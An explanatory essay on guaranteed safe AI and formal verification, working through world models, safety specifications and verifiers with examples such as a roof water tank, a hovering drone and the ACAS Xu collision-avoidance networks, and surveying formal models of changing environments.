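# Formal verification of dynamic environment models for guaranteed safe AI

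## What does a guaranteed safe AI system guarantee?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for deploying AI systems only with a mathematical guarantee about the harm they can do. The guarantee can be a proof that a system never breaks a stated safety rule, or a proved upper limit on the probability that it does. Both kinds of guarantee hold relative to a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how its actions change them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the family its name and a common definition, and contrasts it with current practice, in which developers test a model, ask people to try to break it, and fix the problems they find.

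### Proof and testing

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. Testing checks a program's output on some inputs, while formal verification uses a mathematical model of the program to prove a property for every input, or every sequence of events, that the model allows. There are usually too many cases to test individually. For example, a routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, but a proof that it adds correctly can still be short. If the property is false, the proof attempt may produce a counterexample, which is an input or run on which the program fails. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, names Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use these methods.

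Testing is still the norm for AI systems. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, describes the usual evaluation, in which developers put a finite list of questions to the model, sample its answers, and release the model if the estimated share of unsafe answers is low enough. Dalrymple would prefer to require that, for every initial condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, the probability of an unsafe trajectory is at most $p$. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states that the system and its surroundings pass through.

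Testing can also support estimates of failure rates. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues accept that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. They add that this figure might no longer hold if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars. A proof would no longer hold in that situation either if its model of traffic left out aggressive drivers. Unlike testing, though, a proof covers everything in its model and comes with a written record of what the model assumes.

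The practice of proving things about a machine together with its surroundings predates the term "guaranteed safe AI". Control engineers, for example, routinely prove that a drone's controller keeps it inside a safe region, given equations for how the drone moves. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, asked what it would take to do the same for systems with learned parts. Their verifier takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property, and reports whether the property holds, typically with a counterexample if it does not. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, were more ambitious. They want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof that they obey a given rule, building on George Necula's idea of proof-carrying code from the 1990s. Even an untrustworthy AI could supply such a proof, because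 proofs are easy to check no matter who produced them. The 2024 paper grew out of the Bletchley summit on AI safety, where Dalrymple, Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell found that their agendas were similar.

### The three components, on a roof

The framework consists of a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

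One example is a house with a 100-litre water tank on the roof. Once a minute, a controller reads a gauge and switches a pump on if the reading is below 80 litres, and off otherwise. The owner does not want water coming through the ceiling. An engineer writes down four facts about the house: a running pump adds at most 6 litres a minute, the family draws 0 to 10 litres a minute, the gauge has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falsely reading zero in any given minute, and the day starts with at most 80 litres in the tank.

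In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues turn the components into functions. They start from a set $S$ of world states, a set $A$ of actions and a set $O$ of observations. For the tank, a state is the water level, the actions are *on* and *off*, and an observation is a gauge reading. The AI system enters as a policy:

$$\pi : (O \times A)^* \times O \to \Delta(A)$$

The star means a sequence of any finite length, and $\Delta(A)$ is the set of all probability distributions over actions. So a policy takes the full history of readings and pump commands, plus the latest reading, and returns a probability for each possible next command. The tank's controller is a simple policy that ignores the history and always gives one of the two commands probability 1.

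The world model has the form

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ indicates that the result is a set. From the present state and the chosen action, $m$ yields a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state (a credal set, in the statisticians' term). Suppose the tank holds 70 litres and the pump is on. The new level will lie somewhere between 60 and 76 litres, depending on the pump and the family. For each level in that range there is one distribution, with almost all its probability on a correct reading and 1 in 100,000 on a reading of zero. The model contains all of these distributions and does not single out one as right. Where a modeller can name a single distribution, the set simply has one member.

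A safety specification is a function $\psi : \Pi \times M \to [0,1]$, where $\Pi$ is the set of all policies and $M$ is the set of all world models. Because $\psi$ takes both a policy and a world model, its value can depend on entire trajectories. For the tank, let $\psi$ be the highest probability of an overflow within 24 hours, over every pattern of pumping and drawing that the world model $m$ allows.

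Specifications can be subtler than this. Dalrymple gives one that requires the probability of harm to stay below one in ten thousand, counting only harm that people would have escaped had the AI controller done nothing. On the roof, a cloudburst that fills an open tank while the pump is off would not count against the controller under that specification. Specifications can also omit things people need. A policy that never switches the pump on scores 0 for overflow, and the proof of its safety is valid, but it leaves the family without water. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A safety proof provides only verification.

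The verifier is the procedure that computes $\psi(\pi, m)$, exactly or approximately. It is a function $V_\psi : \Pi \times M \to \mathcal{P}([0,1])$ that takes a policy and a world model and returns a set of numbers between 0 and 1. It returns a set because the exact value is often infeasible to compute. A short argument is enough for the tank. While the gauge works, the pump runs only below 80 litres, so the level never passes 86. Each false reading can add at most 6 litres, so the level is at most 92 after one and 98 after two. An overflow therefore takes at least three false readings in the 1,440 minutes of the day. There are about 497 million ways to choose three of those minutes, and the probability that the gauge fails in any given three is $10^{-15}$. The probability of an overflow is thus at most $5 \times 10^{-7}$, or one in two million, and the verifier returns the interval from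 0 to that number.

A guaranteed safe AI system is the tuple $\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi \rangle$, provided the verifier's output lies in some permissible set. If the owner will accept one chance in a million per day, the tank passes.

The paper also ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, and calls for at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. A level 8 verifier works through the cases and can report after a finite time how much it has not covered. The tank's bound is level 9, meaning that the true probability, relative to the model, is no higher than the stated figure. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check themselves.

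### Outputs and outcomes

Some properties of the tank's controller need no world model. "Whenever the reading is 80 or more, the command is *off*" relates inputs to outputs, so it can be proved from the controller's code alone. "The tank does not overflow" relates inputs to outcomes, so it also depends on equipment such as the pump. Suppose a plumber swaps the pump for one that delivers 30 litres a minute. The proof about readings and commands still holds because the code has not changed. But the tank can now overflow even if the gauge works perfectly, because the pump can still be on at a reading of 79, and another 30 litres brings the total to 109.

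Dalrymple makes the same distinction. A specification about inputs and outputs is enough for a property like adversarial robustness, where small changes to an image must not change a classifier's answer, "but not any physical kind of safety". Nor is it enough to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world in which somebody follows it.

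But the world model only needs enough detail to express the specification, so the tank's model can leave out the water's temperature. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies this to AI agents that act through software tools. Its formal descriptions can focus on the quantities that a contract needs, and they omit the agent's internal reasoning.

### Levels of world model

Some world models deserve much more trust than others. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The tank examples here are illustrations.

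| Level | What stands in for the world | On the roof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model; the assumptions sit in the training data and the system's design | A controller trained by trial and error on real tanks |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts water levels from a year of gauge logs |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular human-made models | A program that proposes many theories of pump, pipes and family, and gives the plumber's own theory a fair share of the probability |
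| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full | One such theory, after the plumber has gone through every line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A 6-litre limit derived from fluid mechanics and the power of the motor |
| 5 | No model; the specification holds in every possible world | The rule that a reading of 80 or more gives *off* |

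Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model, level 0 because nobody has written down the assumptions and level 5 because it makes none. Most claims about outcomes cannot be guaranteed at level 5, because the guarantee would have to hold in every possible world, including one with a 30-litre pump. Designers can mix levels within one system, for instance by using very strict models of the sensors and looser models of the people nearby.

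The term "world model" is confusing at level 1. In much of machine learning, it means a learned internal representation that an AI system uses to predict what comes next. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that such models can predict very well but often don't include the operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints. A safety argument needs to state all three.

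Level 4 depends on a "sound abstraction", for which the paper gives the condition $f \circ a \preceq a \circ g$, best read from left to right. Here $f$ is the real dynamics, $g$ the simplified dynamics, and $a$ the translation from real states to simplified ones. Taking a step in the real system and then simplifying the result must give one of the outcomes of simplifying first and then taking a step in the simplified model. For example, a real pump might deliver 5.3 litres on a cold morning and 5.8 on a warm one, and the simplified model's outcome, "at most 6", includes both. The paper puts hand-made engineering models, such as those behind aircraft controllers, on level 4 or 5. That seems generous, since engineers generally justify such models by measurement rather than by deriving them from physics.

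### Soundness and completeness

A sound over-approximation is a simplified model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verification method as sound if every property it predicts to be true is true, and as complete if it predicts every true property to be true. A safety guarantee needs soundness but not completeness. An incomplete verifier will sometimes return "don't know" about a safe system. The designer then loses a usable system, but the verifier has not approved an unsafe one. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining neural networks, attributes these "don't know" results to bounds that are too loose.

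Suppose the engineer had never looked at the pump and had written a loose bound, "at most 25 litres a minute". The model would still be sound, because 6 is less than 25. But the proof would fail, because 79 plus 25 is 104, and the model would now include overflows that cannot happen in this house. Seshia and colleagues expected the same problem on a larger scale with a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where an over-approximate model would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless.

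Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework paper, nevertheless bases the case for the approach on sound over-approximation. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. That prediction can be accurate without being exact, and it may be all that safety requires. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on the essay, called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations with real content are feasible.

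Soundness also applies only to the object in the proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* constructs neural networks that behave differently when deployed because the deployed arithmetic differs slightly from that of the full-precision network the verifier examined. According to the paper, these networks mislead every sound verifier its authors know of.

### Probability and nondeterminism

The tank's model contains two kinds of uncertainty. It gives a probability that the gauge fails, but only a range for the family's water use, with no probabilities. Computer scientists call this second kind nondeterminism, and economists call it Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that "nondeterministic" does not mean "random". The verifier has to show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the range, as if an adversary could pick the worst one.

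*A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) uses the example of an adversary guessing a fair coin flip to show how randomness and nondeterminism interact. Each side of the coin has a probability of one half, but the adversary decides how likely each guess is. If the adversary guesses without seeing the coin, the probability of a match is one half whatever the strategy. If the adversary sees the coin first, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. A model that combines the two kinds of uncertainty therefore has to specify what the adversary can see.

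Assigning probabilities to a quantity when only its range is known can make a guarantee look better than it is. Suppose the engineer had assumed a typical pattern of water use from last year's bills. The calculated risk of an overflow would drop, since a family that keeps drawing water usually drains the excess before a third false reading. But if the family goes away for a day and draws no water, the lower figure no longer applies. The bound of one in two million still holds, because the range it covers includes a draw of 0 litres.

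Nondeterminism can also represent missing information. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes using it for protocols in which several computers share a task and act in an unknown order. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for modelling people. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and readable, so the world model can give a set of possible behaviours for each person, all of which the verifier checks.

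### What the model has to cover

None of the symbols $\pi$, $m$, $\psi$ and $V_\psi$ stands for the actual house. The paper's main definition, which is in words, therefore adds the condition that the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and should over-approximate them conservatively where feasible. The formal definition in the appendix lacks this condition, and could hardly include it without a symbol for the real world. Any controller would satisfy the formal definition with a world model in which water vanishes on contact with the tank.

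The engineer's model of the roof breaks the condition in a more realistic way. It treats each minute's reading as independent, so a false zero in one minute doesn't affect the chance of another in the next. But real gauges get stuck. A gauge stuck at zero keeps the pump running and floods the ceiling within minutes of the tank reaching 80 litres, even though every step of the proof is correct. To fix the model, the engineer would have to include a stuck gauge among the possible states. The verifier would then return a much worse number, which would give the owner a good reason to buy a second gauge.

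The bound also covers only one day, and only if that day starts with 80 litres or less in the tank. A false reading late in the evening, when nobody is drawing water, can leave almost 92 litres in the tank for the morning, which violates the assumption behind the next day's bound.

As AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust depends more on choices like these. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 successor to Dalrymple's thesis, Ammann writes that people will need to understand and audit the specifications and surrounding assumptions most carefully. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) goes further and calls the 2024 definition "essentially static" because it neglects the long-run behaviour of a learning system. This criticism is about half right. A specification may cover whole trajectories, and a policy that learns from its own history still counts as a single $\pi$. However, the tuple itself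 is fixed, so a new pump or a rewritten controller makes a different tuple, which the old verifier run does not cover.

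## What does a proof about a fixed snapshot leave out?

Most published proofs about neural networks cover a snapshot, meaning one network, one model or one version of a system at one moment. This is much smaller than a full tuple of policy, world model, specification and verifier. Critics call such proofs "static", a word that covers three separate limitations. A proof can avoid one of them and still have the others.

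### What stands still

Some proofs leave out time altogether. They show that a trained network produces an acceptable output for every input in a given region. The tank's rule that a reading of 80 or more switches the pump off is a small example of such a property. In a running system, the next input depends on the last output, so a proof that leaves out what the outputs cause also leaves out which inputs will come next.

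Other proofs cover the closed loop, in which the controller and its environment respond to each other. They establish safety over time, but often only for an environment that behaves in one fixed way. A proof about two aircraft might assume that the other pilot flies straight at constant speed, which leaves out a pilot who turns. Such a proof also leaves out people who change their habits because of the system, like the drivers who grow more aggressive around self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and they advise developers to assume that conditions will shift. A world model can be fixed without having this limitation. The tank's model, for example, never changes but allows for many patterns of water use.

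A proof can also cover every trajectory in a rich environment and still apply to only one version of the system, not to a retrained one. The result can even depend on the software that runs the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest in which tools try to prove or refute properties of networks. The organisers run every claimed counterexample on one fixed version of the software, because rounding differences can decide whether an input very close to a property's boundary violates the property.

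### Outputs and trajectories

A typical network proof establishes a claim of this form:

$$\text{for all } x \in X: \quad f(x) \in Y$$

Here $f$ is the network, $X$ is a region of inputs and $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs. A closed-loop proof establishes something else:

$$\text{for all } s_0 \in S_0, \text{ all permitted } d_0, d_1, d_2, \ldots \text{ and all } t \geq 0: \quad s_t \text{ is safe}$$

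The system starts in some state $s_0$, and each state produces the next by the rule $s_{t+1} = g(s_t, f(s_t), d_t)$, where $g$ is the world model and each $d_t$ is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. This assumes that the controller sees the state directly. Neither $g$ nor $t$ appears in the first claim.

A controller can satisfy the first claim at every step while the closed loop heads for disaster. Suppose a drone should hover over a landing pad and must stay within 10 metres of it. Once a second, the controller reads the drone's position $x$, in metres from the pad, and changes its velocity $v$ by $f(x)$:

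$$f(x) = -x$$
$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + f(x_t)$$

The engineer wants the controller always to push the drone back towards the pad, and the proof takes one line, since the push $-x$ has the opposite sign to the position $x$. If the drone starts at rest 1 metre from the pad, its positions over the next eight seconds are 1, 0, −2, −4, −4, 0, 8 and 16. Every push has the right direction, but the controller ignores speed, so the drone overshoots the pad and each swing is four times as wide as the last.

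The property also isn't necessary for safety. The controller $f(x, v) = -x/4 - v$ brings the drone smoothly back to the pad from the same start, but it breaks the engineer's rule on the way because it has to push away from the pad to slow the drone as it approaches.

Looking one step ahead and blocking any action that leads directly to an unsafe state is not enough, because a state can be safe and still have no available action that keeps the system safe (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*). For example, a car travelling at 30 metres a second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If it is 60 metres from a wall, it can no longer avoid a crash, but a one-step check won't detect the problem until the car is closer. Kresse and colleagues therefore work backwards from a failure until they reach a step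 where a different action would have helped. They tested this on cruise control, a docking task and a simulated car.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers have studied one family of aircraft collision-avoidance controllers both at fixed snapshots and over whole encounters. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, tracks a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and issues one of five advisories to its own aircraft (the ownship). Four are weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the fifth is "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. Its designers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than two gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for certified avionics, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table. The early prototype had 45 networks and took up less than three megabytes.

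There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes in the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It scores each advisory, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of these networks. Each has 300 units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Fixing which units pass on their input makes the network a linear function, but there are up to $2^{300}$ ways to fix them. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to search for an input that violates the property. It temporarily allows some units to break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits into cases only when repeated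 repairs to a unit fail. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds.

| Required behaviour | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: clear of conflict scores no more than 1,500 | 45 | Holds in 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst option | 36 | Holds in 1, fails in 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | Holds | 8 hours |
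| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: never clear of conflict | 42 | Holds | 3 hours |
| Nearby intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Holds | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | n/a |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left: weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |

Three more properties, each for a single network, also held. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the table, and the plan was to retrain the network, which would mean rerunning the proofs.

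In 2017 the ACAS Xu networks were the largest that anyone had verified in this way, by a factor of about ten. They are now easy to verify. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about them, proving 139 properties and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The tools have improved enormously, but the questions that Ladner and colleagues describe are still the kind that Reluplex answered, about what a network outputs when it is given certain numbers.

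The head-on property in the third row shows that such an answer can be far from a guarantee of safety. It covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost exactly ahead, with the ownship flying at 980 feet a second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The two aircraft are closing at over 1,900 feet a second, so they will meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees a second, shifts the ownship's path by less than 30 feet in that time. A near mid-air collision is usually defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally at about the same height. If the aircraft are level with each other, no advisory the system can issue will prevent one, even though the property is true.

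The property was still worth proving, because a network that outputs "clear of conflict" with an aircraft dead ahead is plainly broken, and the proof rules this out for these networks in that region. But Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

### The ACAS Xu aircraft

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined that question for the same prototype under easy conditions. In their model, the intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Once a second, the networks choose a turn rate of 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. A real system would face harder conditions, so one that fails under these cannot be proven safe in general.

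They worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 small sets by the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advisory, and whether the aircraft were changing height relative to each other. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see whether they would have issued the advisory that led there. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the intruder was more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) away, the distance at which an encounter begins. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the state before feeding it to the networks, so strictly speaking they analysed a rounded copy of the system.

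The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

In one encounter, a slow ownship meets a fast intruder. The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but that's too late. Bak and Tran think a longer range might solve this problem. In a more worrying encounter, a fast intruder is coming up from behind, and the ownship is already moving out of its path when the system turns it back in. Without the system there would have been no collision.

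A third encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision. A proof about a small region at either end of the range could easily miss the problem, because it arises when the angle crosses from one end to the other.

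Random testing would have found some of these failures, but not the most surprising ones. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters with no change in relative height, and about one in 88,000 ended in a near collision. The intruder was flying at least 927 feet a second in all of those. The backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at only 390 feet a second.

For part of the operating range, Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe against every intruder in the model. This proof covers ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It involved 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. An earlier study needed 227 processor-hours to check one fixed pair of speeds on a simpler set of networks. Bak and Tran could check the same pair on their larger networks in about a minute. The proof failed for ownship speeds of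 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

This positive result covers only the rounded system, and the original networks could behave differently between the rounded values. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet a second, which the model allows, could fly through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. The evidence that the prototype is unsafe is much stronger than the evidence that part of it is safe, because the collisions they found happen in the original system and at moments when the check takes place.

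The collisions don't contradict the network proofs. The head-on property is about the output of certain networks in a small region of inputs, and it holds even on a trajectory that ends in a collision. But the collisions do show that networks with properties like these can fail to keep aircraft apart. A proof of separation would have to cover the aircraft as well as the networks.

### When a snapshot proof is enough

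Sometimes everything that matters for safety is inside the verified object. If a program must never write outside its own memory, a proof about the program is enough to show this, without a model of the weather or other pilots, assuming that the hardware works.

A proof that the ACAS Xu networks give exactly the same advisory as the original table in every situation would fully establish that the networks copy the table. It wouldn't show that either of them avoids collisions, though the two requirements are easy to confuse. There is reason to worry about the table too, because earlier work had shown that the original proposal for the wider ACAS X family was unsafe.

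That finding comes up in Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, which contains a more interesting way to make a snapshot proof sufficient. Teuber and colleagues wanted guarantees without a time limit, on the grounds that the safety of a car's cruise control shouldn't depend on the length of the trip. Their method starts with a proof about the physical system that doesn't mention a neural network at all. The proof supplies an invariant $I$, which is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. It also supplies a set $A(x)$ of permitted actions for each state $x$ in $I$. Any controller that always chooses a permitted action keeps the system safe forever. All that remains is to check the network:

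$$\text{for all } x \in I: \quad f(x) \in A(x)$$

This has the same form as the claims that Reluplex proved, except that the acceptable outputs now vary with the input. For a car following another, $A(x)$ would permit acceleration only if the car could still brake in time afterwards. The property here comes from a proof about motion, whereas the drone's engineer mistakenly chose one because it sounded sensible. The reasoning about trajectories is therefore done before anyone examines the network.

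Teuber and colleagues applied the method to related networks that issue vertical advisories, such as "do not climb", instead of turns. Bak and Tran studied different networks, so these results neither confirm nor contradict theirs. For an intruder in level flight, Teuber and colleagues analysed eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than clear of conflict. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes on a laptop processor. The other six were unsafe. Analysing each of those took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours because the tool mapped every region of unsafe inputs instead of stopping at the first failure. The number of unsafe regions ranged from 5,259 for one network to 49,428 for another. In one example, the network follows an advisory to climb with one to descend, and a near collision occurs six seconds later.

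The two positive results have no time limit, but the encounter must start inside the invariant, and the proofs leave out clear-of-conflict advisories. Most importantly, the intruder must stay in level flight. When Teuber and colleagues let it climb or descend, even a partial search found counterexamples for both networks that had been proved safe for level flight. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), a study of how well data cover the conditions in which such a system must work, still sets the intruder's climb rate to zero in its case study of the vertical networks.

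## How can an environment that changes over time be modelled formally?

The vertical collision-avoidance networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe in a model where the other aircraft flies level, but unsafe in one where it can climb. Every world model contains choices like this about which states exist and what can follow each one. Several families of models can express these choices, and they differ mainly in how they describe what happens next.

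Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, fit many models of changing environments into one template, the Moore machine. A Moore machine has a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a set $O$ of observations and two functions. The view $v : S \to O$ gives the observation for each state, and the update $u$ takes a state and an action and determines how the state changes. The model is deterministic if $u$ returns one state, nondeterministic if it returns a set of states, and stochastic if it returns a probability distribution over states. If $u$ returns a rate of change, the model is a differential equation.

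### Models that move in steps

A transition system is a set of states, some of them marked as starting states, with a list of the steps allowed from each. For example, an airlock might have two doors, each open or closed, and a controller that ignores any request to open one door while the other is open. This system has four states, and starting with both doors closed, it can reach all of them except the one with both doors open. A verifier can prove this by following every allowed step until it finds no new states.

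Transition systems don't represent how likely an event is. If a latch on the airlock occasionally fails, the modeller can only include the failure or leave it out, and including it makes the property "never both open" false, however rare the failure is. Transition systems also grow quickly with the number of components. A system of 20 doors, each open or closed, has more than a million possible states.

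A Markov decision process replaces the list of allowed steps with a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching each next state $s'$ from state $s$ under action $a$. Suppose a pump is good, worn or broken, and its owner decides each day whether to run or service it. A good pump that runs has a 5% chance of becoming worn that day, and a worn pump that runs has a 20% chance of breaking. Without servicing, a good pump has a $0.05 \times 0.2$, or 1%, chance of breaking within two days. If the owner services every worn pump and servicing always works, the probability of a breakdown in the model is zero.

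The model requires an exact probability for every step, even for steps that nobody has observed often enough to estimate one. Using a set of distributions instead removes this requirement, but makes the calculation harder.

### What the state has to remember

In a Markov decision process, the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. This is called the Markov assumption.

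Whether the assumption holds depends on what the modeller puts in the state. The hovering drone with the faulty controller passes through position 0 twice. A second after the first pass it is at −2, and a second after the second pass it is at 8, so the modeller can't predict where it goes next from its position alone. Adding velocity to the state makes the prediction possible, because the velocity is −2 on the first pass and 8 on the second.

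A modeller can add other facts about the past to the state in the same way. The output of the ACAS Xu networks depends on the previous advisory, so Bak and Tran included it in the state of their two-aircraft model. If a worn pump becomes more likely to break with each day of use, the modeller can split the state "worn" into "worn for one day", "worn for two days" and so on.

Facts that the controller cannot observe are harder to model. A modeller can add "the gauge is stuck" to the states of the water tank, but the controller still receives only the reading. One solution is to include in the state the probability that the gauge is stuck, given all the readings and commands so far. This probability, called a belief, satisfies the Markov assumption even when the readings alone do not. But a belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so the model needs infinitely many states to represent a gauge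 that is either stuck or not.

A modeller can always satisfy the Markov assumption by including the entire history in the state. But the last ten readings of a gauge with 100 possible values already have $10^{20}$ possible combinations, and a state that includes the entire history never recurs. Verification depends heavily on states recurring, so the modeller has to decide which parts of the history to leave out.

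### Continuous motion and sudden switches

A differential equation gives the rate of change at every instant, typically as $dx/dt = f(x, a, d)$ for a state $x$, an action $a$ and a disturbance $d$. For example, the temperature $T$ of a room whose heating settles at 20 degrees might follow $dT/dt = -0.105\,(T - 20)$, which shrinks the gap between $T$ and 20 by about 10% an hour. Because the equation covers every instant, a proof about it also covers collisions between two checks, which the once-a-second analysis of ACAS Xu could miss.

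Few differential equations have solutions that can be written as a formula. A computer can simulate an equation, but each simulation follows only one trajectory from one starting state, with rounding errors. The equation also doesn't specify the starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not determine.

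Most controlled machines also undergo sudden changes, which are hard to describe with a single smooth equation. A hybrid automaton therefore combines a finite set of modes with a differential equation for each. Every mode has a condition for staying in it, and every switch between modes has a condition for taking it and a rule for resetting the state. For example, a thermostat might heat a room to 22 degrees, then switch off and let the room cool to 18. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) describes hybrid programs, which are closely related to hybrid automata and mix ordinary computation with differential equations. Teuber and colleagues used the logic of hybrid programs in their proofs about the vertical networks.

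Hybrid automata are so expressive that no algorithm can decide for every one of them whether it ever reaches an unsafe state. Some models also allow infinitely many events in a finite time, which affects how long a guarantee lasts. For example, if a ball loses half its speed at every bounce, each flight takes half as long as the one before. If the first flight lasts one second, the model fits infinitely many bounces into the first two seconds, so a proof that covers every bounce would still not cover the third second.

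### Probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program is a program that can draw random values and discard runs that are inconsistent with an observation. A program that models the loading of a ferry might draw the number of lorries that arrive, draw a weight for each, load them in order and return whether the deck is over its limit. If a weighbridge measures the first lorry at 30 tonnes, the program keeps only the runs consistent with that measurement.

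The number of lorries varies from run to run, which would be clumsy to express in a fixed table of states. Dalrymple and colleagues call probabilistic programs a promising way to write world models for AI systems and suggest that language models could write many of these programs.

Guarantees are hard to get from a probabilistic program. Calculating the exact probability of an overload requires summing over every possible run, and there may be infinitely many. Sampling is easier but gives only an estimate. If the chance of an overload is 1 in 5,000, a sample of 10,000 runs will contain no overloads about one time in seven. A basic probabilistic program also has to give every unknown a probability, so it needs an extension to represent a quantity for which only a range is known.

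### Sound abstraction

Models with continuous states are often too large to check directly, so verifiers replace them with smaller ones. A smaller model is a sound abstraction if it can match whatever the real system can do next. This is the condition $f \circ a \preceq a \circ g$ behind level 4 of the world models. The formula is read left to right, so $f \circ a$ applies the real dynamics $f$ and then translates the result into abstract states with $a$, while $a \circ g$ translates first and then applies the smaller model's dynamics $g$. The more common right-to-left order would fail here because $f$ would be applied to abstract states, and it is defined only on real ones.

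The heated room shows how this works. Suppose somebody reads its temperature once an hour and finds that it follows

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + 2 + w_t, \qquad -0.5 \leq w_t \leq 0.5$$

where $w_t$ stands for sun, draughts and open doors. The temperature can take infinitely many values, so the modeller tracks only which 2-degree band it is in. From the band 20 to 22, the lowest possible next value is $0.9 \times 20 + 2 - 0.5 = 19.5$ and the highest is $0.9 \times 22 + 2 + 0.5 = 22.3$. The abstract model must therefore allow three next bands. The same sum for the other bands gives:

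| Present band | Possible next values | Next bands the model must allow |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | 14.1 to 16.9 | 14–16, 16–18 |
| 16 to 18 | 15.9 to 18.7 | 14–16, 16–18, 18–20 |
| 18 to 20 | 17.7 to 20.5 | 16–18, 18–20, 20–22 |
| 20 to 22 | 19.5 to 22.3 | 18–20, 20–22, 22–24 |
| 22 to 24 | 21.3 to 24.1 | 20–22, 22–24, 24–26 |
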